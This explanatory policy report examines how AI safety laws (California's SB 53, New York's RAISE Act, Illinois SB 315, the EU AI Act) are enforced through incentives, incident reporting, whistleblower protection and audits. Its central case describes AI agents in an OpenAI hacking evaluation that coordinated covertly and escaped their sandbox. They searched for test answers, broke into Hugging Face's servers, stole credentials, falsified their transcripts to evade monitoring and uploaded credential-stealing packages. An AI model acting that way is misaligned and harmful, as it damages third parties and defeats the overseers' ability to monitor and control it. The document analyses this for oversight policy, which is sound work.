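# How governments and AI developers can be made to follow AI safety rules

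## Why AI safety rules need enforcement

AI safety rules are meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping their developers' control. A typical rule requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft or report accidents. Enforcement is anything that gives those bound by a rule a reason to follow it, such as inspections, fines, lawsuits or rewards for good conduct.

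AI safety rules apply to both frontier developers and governments. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments also need reasons to comply, because they use the same models, compete with one another over them and decide how firmly to apply their own laws.

The rules take three forms: safety frameworks, statutes and international agreements. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would write such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so, while six others that made the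 promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Statutes are laws that a legislature passes, usually with penalties. International agreements create binding obligations between governments. One example is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which *Position* (2026), a paper on checking AI safety claims, cites alongside the main statutes.

### What four laws require

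California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Since 1 January 2026, the law has covered developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. It requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

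New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a framework that is reviewed at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note a shorter deadline for incident reports and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. This law goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

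The EU AI Act covers more models, because its strictest tier starts at 10²⁵ operations used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties for that tier: evaluating models, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet these duties, and calls for a safety framework and, in most cases, outside evaluators. Developers that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, still have to meet the duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, notes that they must show the European Commission that they comply with the Act by other adequate means. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

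### How SB 53 makes a company's framework binding

SB 53 sets few safety standards itself. It lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the developer supplies the content. The statute requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

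SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own frontier AI framework. Suppose a company has promised in its framework to finish testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Without the statute, a company that skipped the tests would risk little beyond criticism. Under SB 53, skipping them is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue under it. Another provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

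*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a bargain in which companies design their own practices and public bodies check their claims. This lets the rules keep up with the technology and leaves technical choices to the people who know most about the models, but it also lets developers decide how much they are required to do. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Such wording would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a developer had broken its commitments.

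SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its promise, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. To test how well outsiders can follow such changes, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and compared the changes with each company's own account of its revision. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if naming the general type of commitment counts as identifying the change. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the accounts omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Whatever the exact figures, the law lets a company justify a revision in general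 terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change.

### Why a developer may break a rule it agrees with

A company can break a rule it sincerely thinks is wise, partly because most of the harm would fall on other people. If thieves steal a model and use it to attack hospitals, the patients lose far more than the developer, which loses some business. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that this mismatch was a reason for several older American security regimes. For instance, more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of high-risk chemical sites, but a plant's owner bears only part of the harm from an attack and so has too little reason to pay for enough protection.

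Competition adds to the problem. Suppose two developers both favour an extra month of testing. If only one does it, that developer loses a month of sales, and the public is still exposed to its rival's less-tested model. Each may therefore skip the extra testing, even though both would prefer that both did it. Mitch and colleagues argue that a developer likewise has less reason to invest in security if it believes its peers are not doing so. They also cite former employees of AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by reluctance to slow down.

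Breaches are also hard to detect. When xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, Stelling and colleagues could identify a broken commitment because xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Outsiders could see that the document was missing, but a skipped test or a lapse in guarding the model's weights would not be publicly visible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

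### How far companies have kept voluntary commitments

The best test of whether goodwill alone is enough comes from promises that AI companies made to the White House. Fifteen companies made eight commitments on safety, security and public trust in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. No one was responsible for monitoring whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

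The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting model weights.

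More than a year after most of the companies had signed the commitments, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise or kept it without documenting it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. High scores can also mislead, because several companies met the commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images only by making no models that produce them. Nobody can tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the commitments.

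Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry, and the scores predate Anthropic's replacement of its policy in February 2026. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most developers could promise much more using provisions that already exist.

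### When compliance pays

A simple condition brings these pressures together. A firm that cares only about cost complies with a rule when

C ≤ p(F + R) + L + B

The left side is the cost of obeying. The right side is what the firm expects to lose by disobeying.

| Term | Meaning | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of complying, including delay | Equal rules for rivals, which make delay less costly |
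| p | Detection probability: the chance that a breach is found and leads to a sanction | Incident reports, whistleblowers, audits, resident inspectors, verification of computing power |
| F | Fine or equivalent sanction | Penalties, loss of a licence, stop orders |
| R | Loss of reputation | Publication of breaches, pressure from customers and industry bodies |
| L | Expected liability that compliance avoids | Liability law and insurance |
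| B | Benefits reserved for compliant firms | Government contracts, certificates, legal safe harbours |

Suppose a required test delays a release by a month, at a cost of $50 million, and a developer that skips the test has a 10% chance of being caught. The fine is $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, and no lawsuit or contract is at stake. The expected fine is only $100,000, so the developer complies only if being caught would also cost it at least $499 million in lost reputation. A tenfold increase in the fine lowers that figure only to $490 million. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would lower it to $99 million, as would cutting the cost of delay to $10 million, which might happen if every rival had to run the same test. When penalties are this small compared with the cost of delay, better detection and equal treatment of competitors do more to encourage compliance than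 a moderately larger fine.

L is outside the bracket because a harmful accident can lead to a lawsuit even if no regulator noticed the breach behind it. L therefore already includes the chance that harm occurs and that the victims win. B is outside the bracket because it counts only benefits that a firm could not get by cheating. If a careless inspector certifies a firm that breaks the rules, that firm gets the benefits of certification too, and B shrinks towards zero.

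This condition can underestimate compliance, because many engineers and managers follow safety rules that they regard as part of competent work. Mitch and colleagues suggest that firms may follow a standard more meaningfully if they helped write it than if a government imposed it.

Some breaches are honest mistakes. In a large organisation, specialisation can prevent every department from seeing how far the whole has departed from its own rules, an idea Zhu borrows from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. A larger fine does little about a breach that nobody chose, although an audit may catch it.

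Teams within a company may also disagree about releasing a model. If the safety team wants to hold it back and the sales team wants to ship it, the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide. Stelling and colleagues found little in the twelve companies' safety frameworks that would strengthen the safety team's position. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit.

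Penalties are least effective against governments. A fine that a public agency pays into the treasury that funds it costs the state nothing, and no international court may have power over a country that breaks a treaty. Enforcement against governments therefore has to rely more on public exposure, domestic courts and the reactions of other states.

### Four elements of a compliance regime

Incentives need institutions to deliver them. Mitch and colleagues studied security rules for American chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, government contractors, cloud providers, health records and payment cards. In each case an oversight body had concluded that market forces would not produce enough protection and used "carrots or sticks" to change the calculation. The researchers identified four elements that such a compliance regime needs:

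- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning an organisation with the legal authority, money and expertise to run the regime
- clear requirements that firms can follow and inspectors can check
- verification of compliance, through audits, reports or continuous monitoring
- enforcement mechanisms, such as penalties, loss of benefits or public disclosure

Their cases show what happens when one element is weak. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American power grid relied for years on voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow. It asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The office that protects American health records had legal powers but too few investigative staff. Their number fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose. In the payment card industry, some scanning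 tools used for verification missed known weaknesses, so insecure firms received certificates.

These examples make a good case that each element matters, but they do not establish which kind of regime works best. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data on the security of firms under these regimes to draw firm conclusions about results. They still rate the likelihood of compliance as high under government-enforced AI standards, medium-low under industry certification and low under self-regulation. Those ratings are informed judgements based on the case studies and 17 interviews, which included relatively few current employees of AI companies.

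Verification is the least developed part of the American AI laws. California's legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, these states will depend largely on what developers and their employees report.

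## Incident reports and whistleblowers

An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Aviation and nuclear operators have long had to file similar reports, because they usually learn of trouble first and an inspector might never learn of it. The weakness of a reporting duty is that it relies on the company to supply evidence of its own failures. The company has more reason to report them if someone else might reveal them. If an incident is confined to the company's computers, only an employee is likely to be able to reveal it.

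### How a report works under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may send an amended report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents.

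The Office must review every report a developer sends. The Office or the Attorney General may then pass it to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The public cannot obtain the report under California's records law and will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the Office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

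### The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking skills in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in shared software. They reached the internet and looked for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* puts the number of agents at about 1,200, of which 700 took part in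 the attack.

Most of the intrusion came from agents running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

OpenAI had several warnings before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and resumed testing. It traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20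 July and said so publicly the next day.

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, but the reporting section doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as discovery. If the breach was a reportable incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. If the alert on 27 June counted as discovery, the report was due by 12 July, when the agents were still spreading through Hugging Face's servers.

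### The breach under California's definition

SB 53 probably did not require a report. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them must involve physical harm or enormous financial damage.

| Reportable event under SB 53 | The July 2026 breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that causes death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
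| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does damage worth over $1 billion | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

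The deception category comes closest. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, as LawAI notes, which could count as deceiving OpenAI's monitoring. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but this one was designed to measure hacking. The agents' behaviour must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could quote OpenAI, which called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed. The company's lawyers could answer that the agents were cheating on a test and came nowhere near injuring 50 people. Both readings are reasonable, so a developer that chose not to report would run little legal risk.

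California officials took the narrower view and said that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The research model may also have been too small for SB 53 to require a report. The law requires reports only about models above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and encourages them for smaller models. OpenAI has described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but LawAI found no public data that settles whether it passed the threshold. LawAI also expects more efficient training methods to produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. Even Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which defends the law's limited scope, accepts that a fixed threshold can become a poor measure of the capability it was meant to capture.

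### The breach under the EU's definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
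- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared but never adapted the definition. Of the four outcomes, only harm to property plausibly fits the July breach, and LawAI finds that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. So on a literal reading, OpenAI did not have to report the breach in Europe either.

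A broader reading depends on the European Commission's guidelines, which extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Their examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. LawAI argues that "self" implies a model can be the source of a breach as well as its target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, supports this view. It requires a report within five days if a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has said that it will follow its own guidelines.

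The Act also applies mainly to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the research model was never for sale. LawAI's answer relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack. Since the definition covers indirect causes, Sol's involvement could trigger the duty to report, and a report that left out the research model, the main one in the attack, would omit much of the relevant information. This argument would fail if OpenAI had run the same evaluation with the research model alone.

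OpenAI reported the July breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, the public registry from which Ruby programmers download software. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. Publicity may also have contributed, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the July intrusion, while the RubyGems incident came to light later. Two cases are too few to establish the cause, but they make it hard to treat the July report as proof that the European duty works, because a company that is unsure whether it must report can decide case by case.

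### Proposed repairs and California's AB 1

Governor Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told officials to recommend a wider definition of critical safety incidents. LawAI advised the state to base the definition on events that a developer can observe instead of judgements about risk. Under this proposal, a developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not harm followed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, and officials could add new categories without new legislation.

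OpenAI's staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. If this definition had applied and that access had counted as circumventing controls, even SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required a report to the state by mid-June, almost a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers in the July breach.

An early report is useful only if the authority can act on it. LawAI therefore proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with outside experts and publish what it finds. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The Office could also send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness, which SB 53 does not allow.

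LawAI also wants developers to report near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and anything else they consider important to public safety or national security.

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would adopt part of this programme. It would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer and cut the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have one hour where lives are at imminent risk. The bill would also place independent evaluators inside large developers and let the state issue emergency orders.

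AB 1 would also lower two thresholds. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the threshold for catastrophic risk would fall from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill, the law would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure. The lower harm threshold alone would not have made the July breach reportable, because nobody is known to have died or suffered serious injury. The new loss-of-control category matters more for such incidents.

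A 24-hour deadline limits what a report can contain. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on 20 July but did not publish its full technical account until 26 August. On 21 July, it could have told California that its agents had escaped and entered another company's systems, which is enough to warn others. The state would need a second report to learn why it happened, but SB 53 leaves follow-up reports optional.

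The bill cannot move forward until the legislature returns in January 2027. Congress could act first. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would block state laws on AI-model development for three years.

### Too many reports, or too little looking

A broad reporting duty can overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. American banks send the Treasury millions of reports of suspicious transactions every year, partly because a bank risks a penalty for missing one and loses little by sending a useless one. AI developers could do the same. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found agents increasingly searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. If every such attempt counted as circumventing controls, one training run might generate thousands of reports.

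The small number of developers makes this problem easier to manage than in banking. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two companies publicly known to have trained a model above SB 53's threshold, OpenAI and xAI. A regulator can also require immediate notice of an attack on outsiders but only a periodic summary of minor attempts. The quarterly risk reports in LawAI's proposal could include these summaries. However, the proposal's category for circumventing controls has no minimum severity and would probably need one.

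The other objection is that reporting duties discourage monitoring, because developers only have to report the incidents they discover. LawAI would counter this by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would help against a company that switched off its monitoring, but it would help less in a case like the 27 June incident, when the monitoring worked and the staff who saw the alert misjudged it.

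### What aviation offers in return for a report

Aviation regulators encourage people to report safety problems by offering them leniency. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an air traffic clearance and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

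The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes an event to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards and issue alerts. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days.

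The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Airlines and pilots must report accidents under separate rules. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people trust it. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to estimate how often a hazard occurs or how many accidents the system has prevented.

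LawAI suggests that the EU could borrow aviation's approach to reporting, either by fully protecting developers from sanctions when they report or by promising to treat those that report everything as acting in good faith. But aviation's approach works for individuals who could otherwise lose their licences, and AI engineers don't have licences. A closer model is a separate FAA programme that spares airlines a civil penalty if they promptly disclose a violation and correct it.

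An AI company that reports an incident may benefit more from confidentiality than from immunity from fines. Suppose reporting an escape would cost a developer $20 million in lost business and reveal a lapse that carries a $1 million fine. If the developer hides the escape and someone exposes it, it loses $60 million in business and pays two such fines, one for the lapse and one for the failure to report. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 34%. Waiving the developer's fine for the lapse if it reports lowers that threshold to 32%. Keeping the report confidential instead, so that it costs only $4 million in lost business, lowers the threshold to 8%.

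Confidentiality is harder to provide in AI than in aviation because there are only a handful of developers, so a detailed account of a model's escape could reveal which one it came from. Confidentiality also has a drawback for the public, since customers and investors cannot respond to incidents they never hear about. An aviation-style system therefore suits near misses and honest mistakes better than attacks on outsiders, for which compulsory reporting makes more sense.

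In this example, whether a developer reports an incident still depends on the chance of exposure. Hugging Face, an outside victim with its own security team, was a witness to the escape, but there would have been no such witness if the escape had stayed within OpenAI's network.

### Whom SB 53 protects

California law already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 extended that protection by turning safety promises into legal duties. An employee of a large developer can now report that the company has broken its own safety framework, made misleading statements about it or failed to report a critical safety incident, and can sue if the company retaliates.

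SB 53 protects fewer people when the danger they report breaks no law. The protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The report may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team.

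Suppose an OpenAI engineer saw agents reaching the internet in late May and wanted to tell the state. If the event was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI broke no law by not reporting it. The catastrophic-risk provision would protect the engineer only if their job made them a covered employee and they had reasonable grounds to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The gap in the incident definition therefore weakens whistleblower protection as well as incident reporting, and a wider definition would fix both.

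Contractors generally have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. Outside organisations that evaluate models generally have none either. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. LawAI considers the employee's own lawsuit, which can bring damages and a court order, a stronger deterrent. SB 53 helps employees who sue by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer.

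SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously, and to give those who report monthly updates (FindLaw). Developers must inform their boards of the disclosures every quarter. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the law more broadly but credits it with permitting internal reports and reminding employees of their rights.

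Late changes to the bill account for some of these limits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An earlier version on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, opened the anonymous channel to any "employee" and set the harm threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators later lowered that threshold but allowed fewer people to report.

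### Federal law, EU law and confidentiality agreements

American federal law protects whistleblowers in particular fields, such as nuclear safety and securities fraud, but has no equivalent for AI safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors. Without such a law, a Californian who takes a warning to "a federal authority" may struggle to find the right one because, as LawAI notes, none has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

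The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an online channel for anonymous reports. But the directive covers only reports of suspected breaches of EU law, and it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company. An employee worried about such a model therefore can't be sure of protection.

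Employees may also have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. The ban does not cover conversations with journalists or apply to contractors' agreements.

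### Paying for information

Protection from retaliation reduces a whistleblower's losses but rarely eliminates them. In a small industry, someone may win a lawsuit and still find that no other company will hire them. Two American programmes also pay people for information.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023. The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In the 2024 financial year whistleblowers filed 979 such suits, and the government recovered about $2.4 billion from suits of this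 kind.

Paying whistleblowers appears to expose more fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and False Claims Act rewards are often available, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) measured misconduct more directly. It found that when the SEC's reward programme began, fraud fell more at companies newly exposed to rewards than at companies that similar state laws already covered.

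Critics worry that rewards attract worthless tips. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. But a study of the False Claims Act by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when court rulings made rewards easier to win, people filed more suits and the government joined a larger share of them. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen.

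Neither programme fits AI safety well. The SEC can pay for a tip that a developer misled its investors, and the False Claims Act could apply if a developer lied about safety to win federal money, but neither covers a developer that runs a dangerous test without deceiving investors or the government. Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve little, because the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million and the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed that amount. Even a 30% share of that fine would be $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer whose shares in the company are worth millions to report a violation. A state that wanted to pay AI whistleblowers would need much larger fines or a separate fund for awards.

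## Audits and inspectors inside AI companies

Incident reports and whistleblowers reveal only what someone inside a company notices and chooses to pass on. In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer does what a rule or its own framework says. Accountants have audited company finances for more than a century, but audits of AI developers are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had no more access to AI models than an ordinary user. Few examined anything beyond the models, such as how a company makes decisions about risk.

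### What an auditor examines

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that nobody will use a new model, even inside the company, until staff have tested whether it can help make biological weapons. An auditor could check that promise against five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Unredacted risk reports, records of release decisions, incident logs | Whether the company had a procedure and recorded following it |
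| Staff | Interviews with safety, security and product teams | Whether people follow the procedure when a deadline is close |
| Test results | Raw results and logs, and the means to rerun some tests | Whether the company ran the tests it described and reported the bad results too |
| Models | Several versions, including some with the safeguards switched off | What a model can do if its safeguards fail |
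| Internal use | A list of unreleased models, their permissions and the computing power they use | Whether the riskiest system is one that the public never sees |

Audits can easily overlook a company's internal use of AI. Developers also run research models, early versions and internal tools with wider permissions, so an auditor who studies only the main product can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company. Before the Hugging Face breach, an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger entirely, because an unreleased research model was behind most of that intrusion.

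Audit findings also go out of date. A company can change a model's risks without retraining it, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change.

One proposal sets out four levels of audit. At the first, a small team spends a few weeks testing one system and reading a limited set of internal documents. The team can find obvious dangers and missing safeguards, but it takes most of what the company says on trust. At the second level, auditors spend months examining the company's records, interviewing staff and repeating a sample of the company's tests. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not a training run that the company has hidden. At the third level, auditors stay for years and may examine anything. The fourth level is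 for cases in which the company may be trying to deceive the auditors, and it requires surprise inspections and checks on the computing hardware.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only first-level audits could be done immediately and expected second-level audits to become practical later that year. They estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The estimates are rough, and many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote audits. But even $5 million would be only 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, so the fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

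Access is harder to secure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word, so a reluctant developer can dispute how much access it must give. Developers have good reasons for caution, since a leak of a model's weights could be disastrous. Other industries handle this by having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under contracts that penalise leaks.

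### Following a framework and being safe

An audit can find that a developer kept every promise in its framework without showing that its models are safe. In the biological weapons example, an auditor checking adherence would check whether staff ran the test before anyone used the model, whether the result fell below the company's threshold and whether the right executive approved it. An auditor judging safety would ask whether the test was hard enough to reveal the danger and whether the threshold was sensible. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes confirming that a developer's own assessment was sound from testing its safety claims by independent methods.

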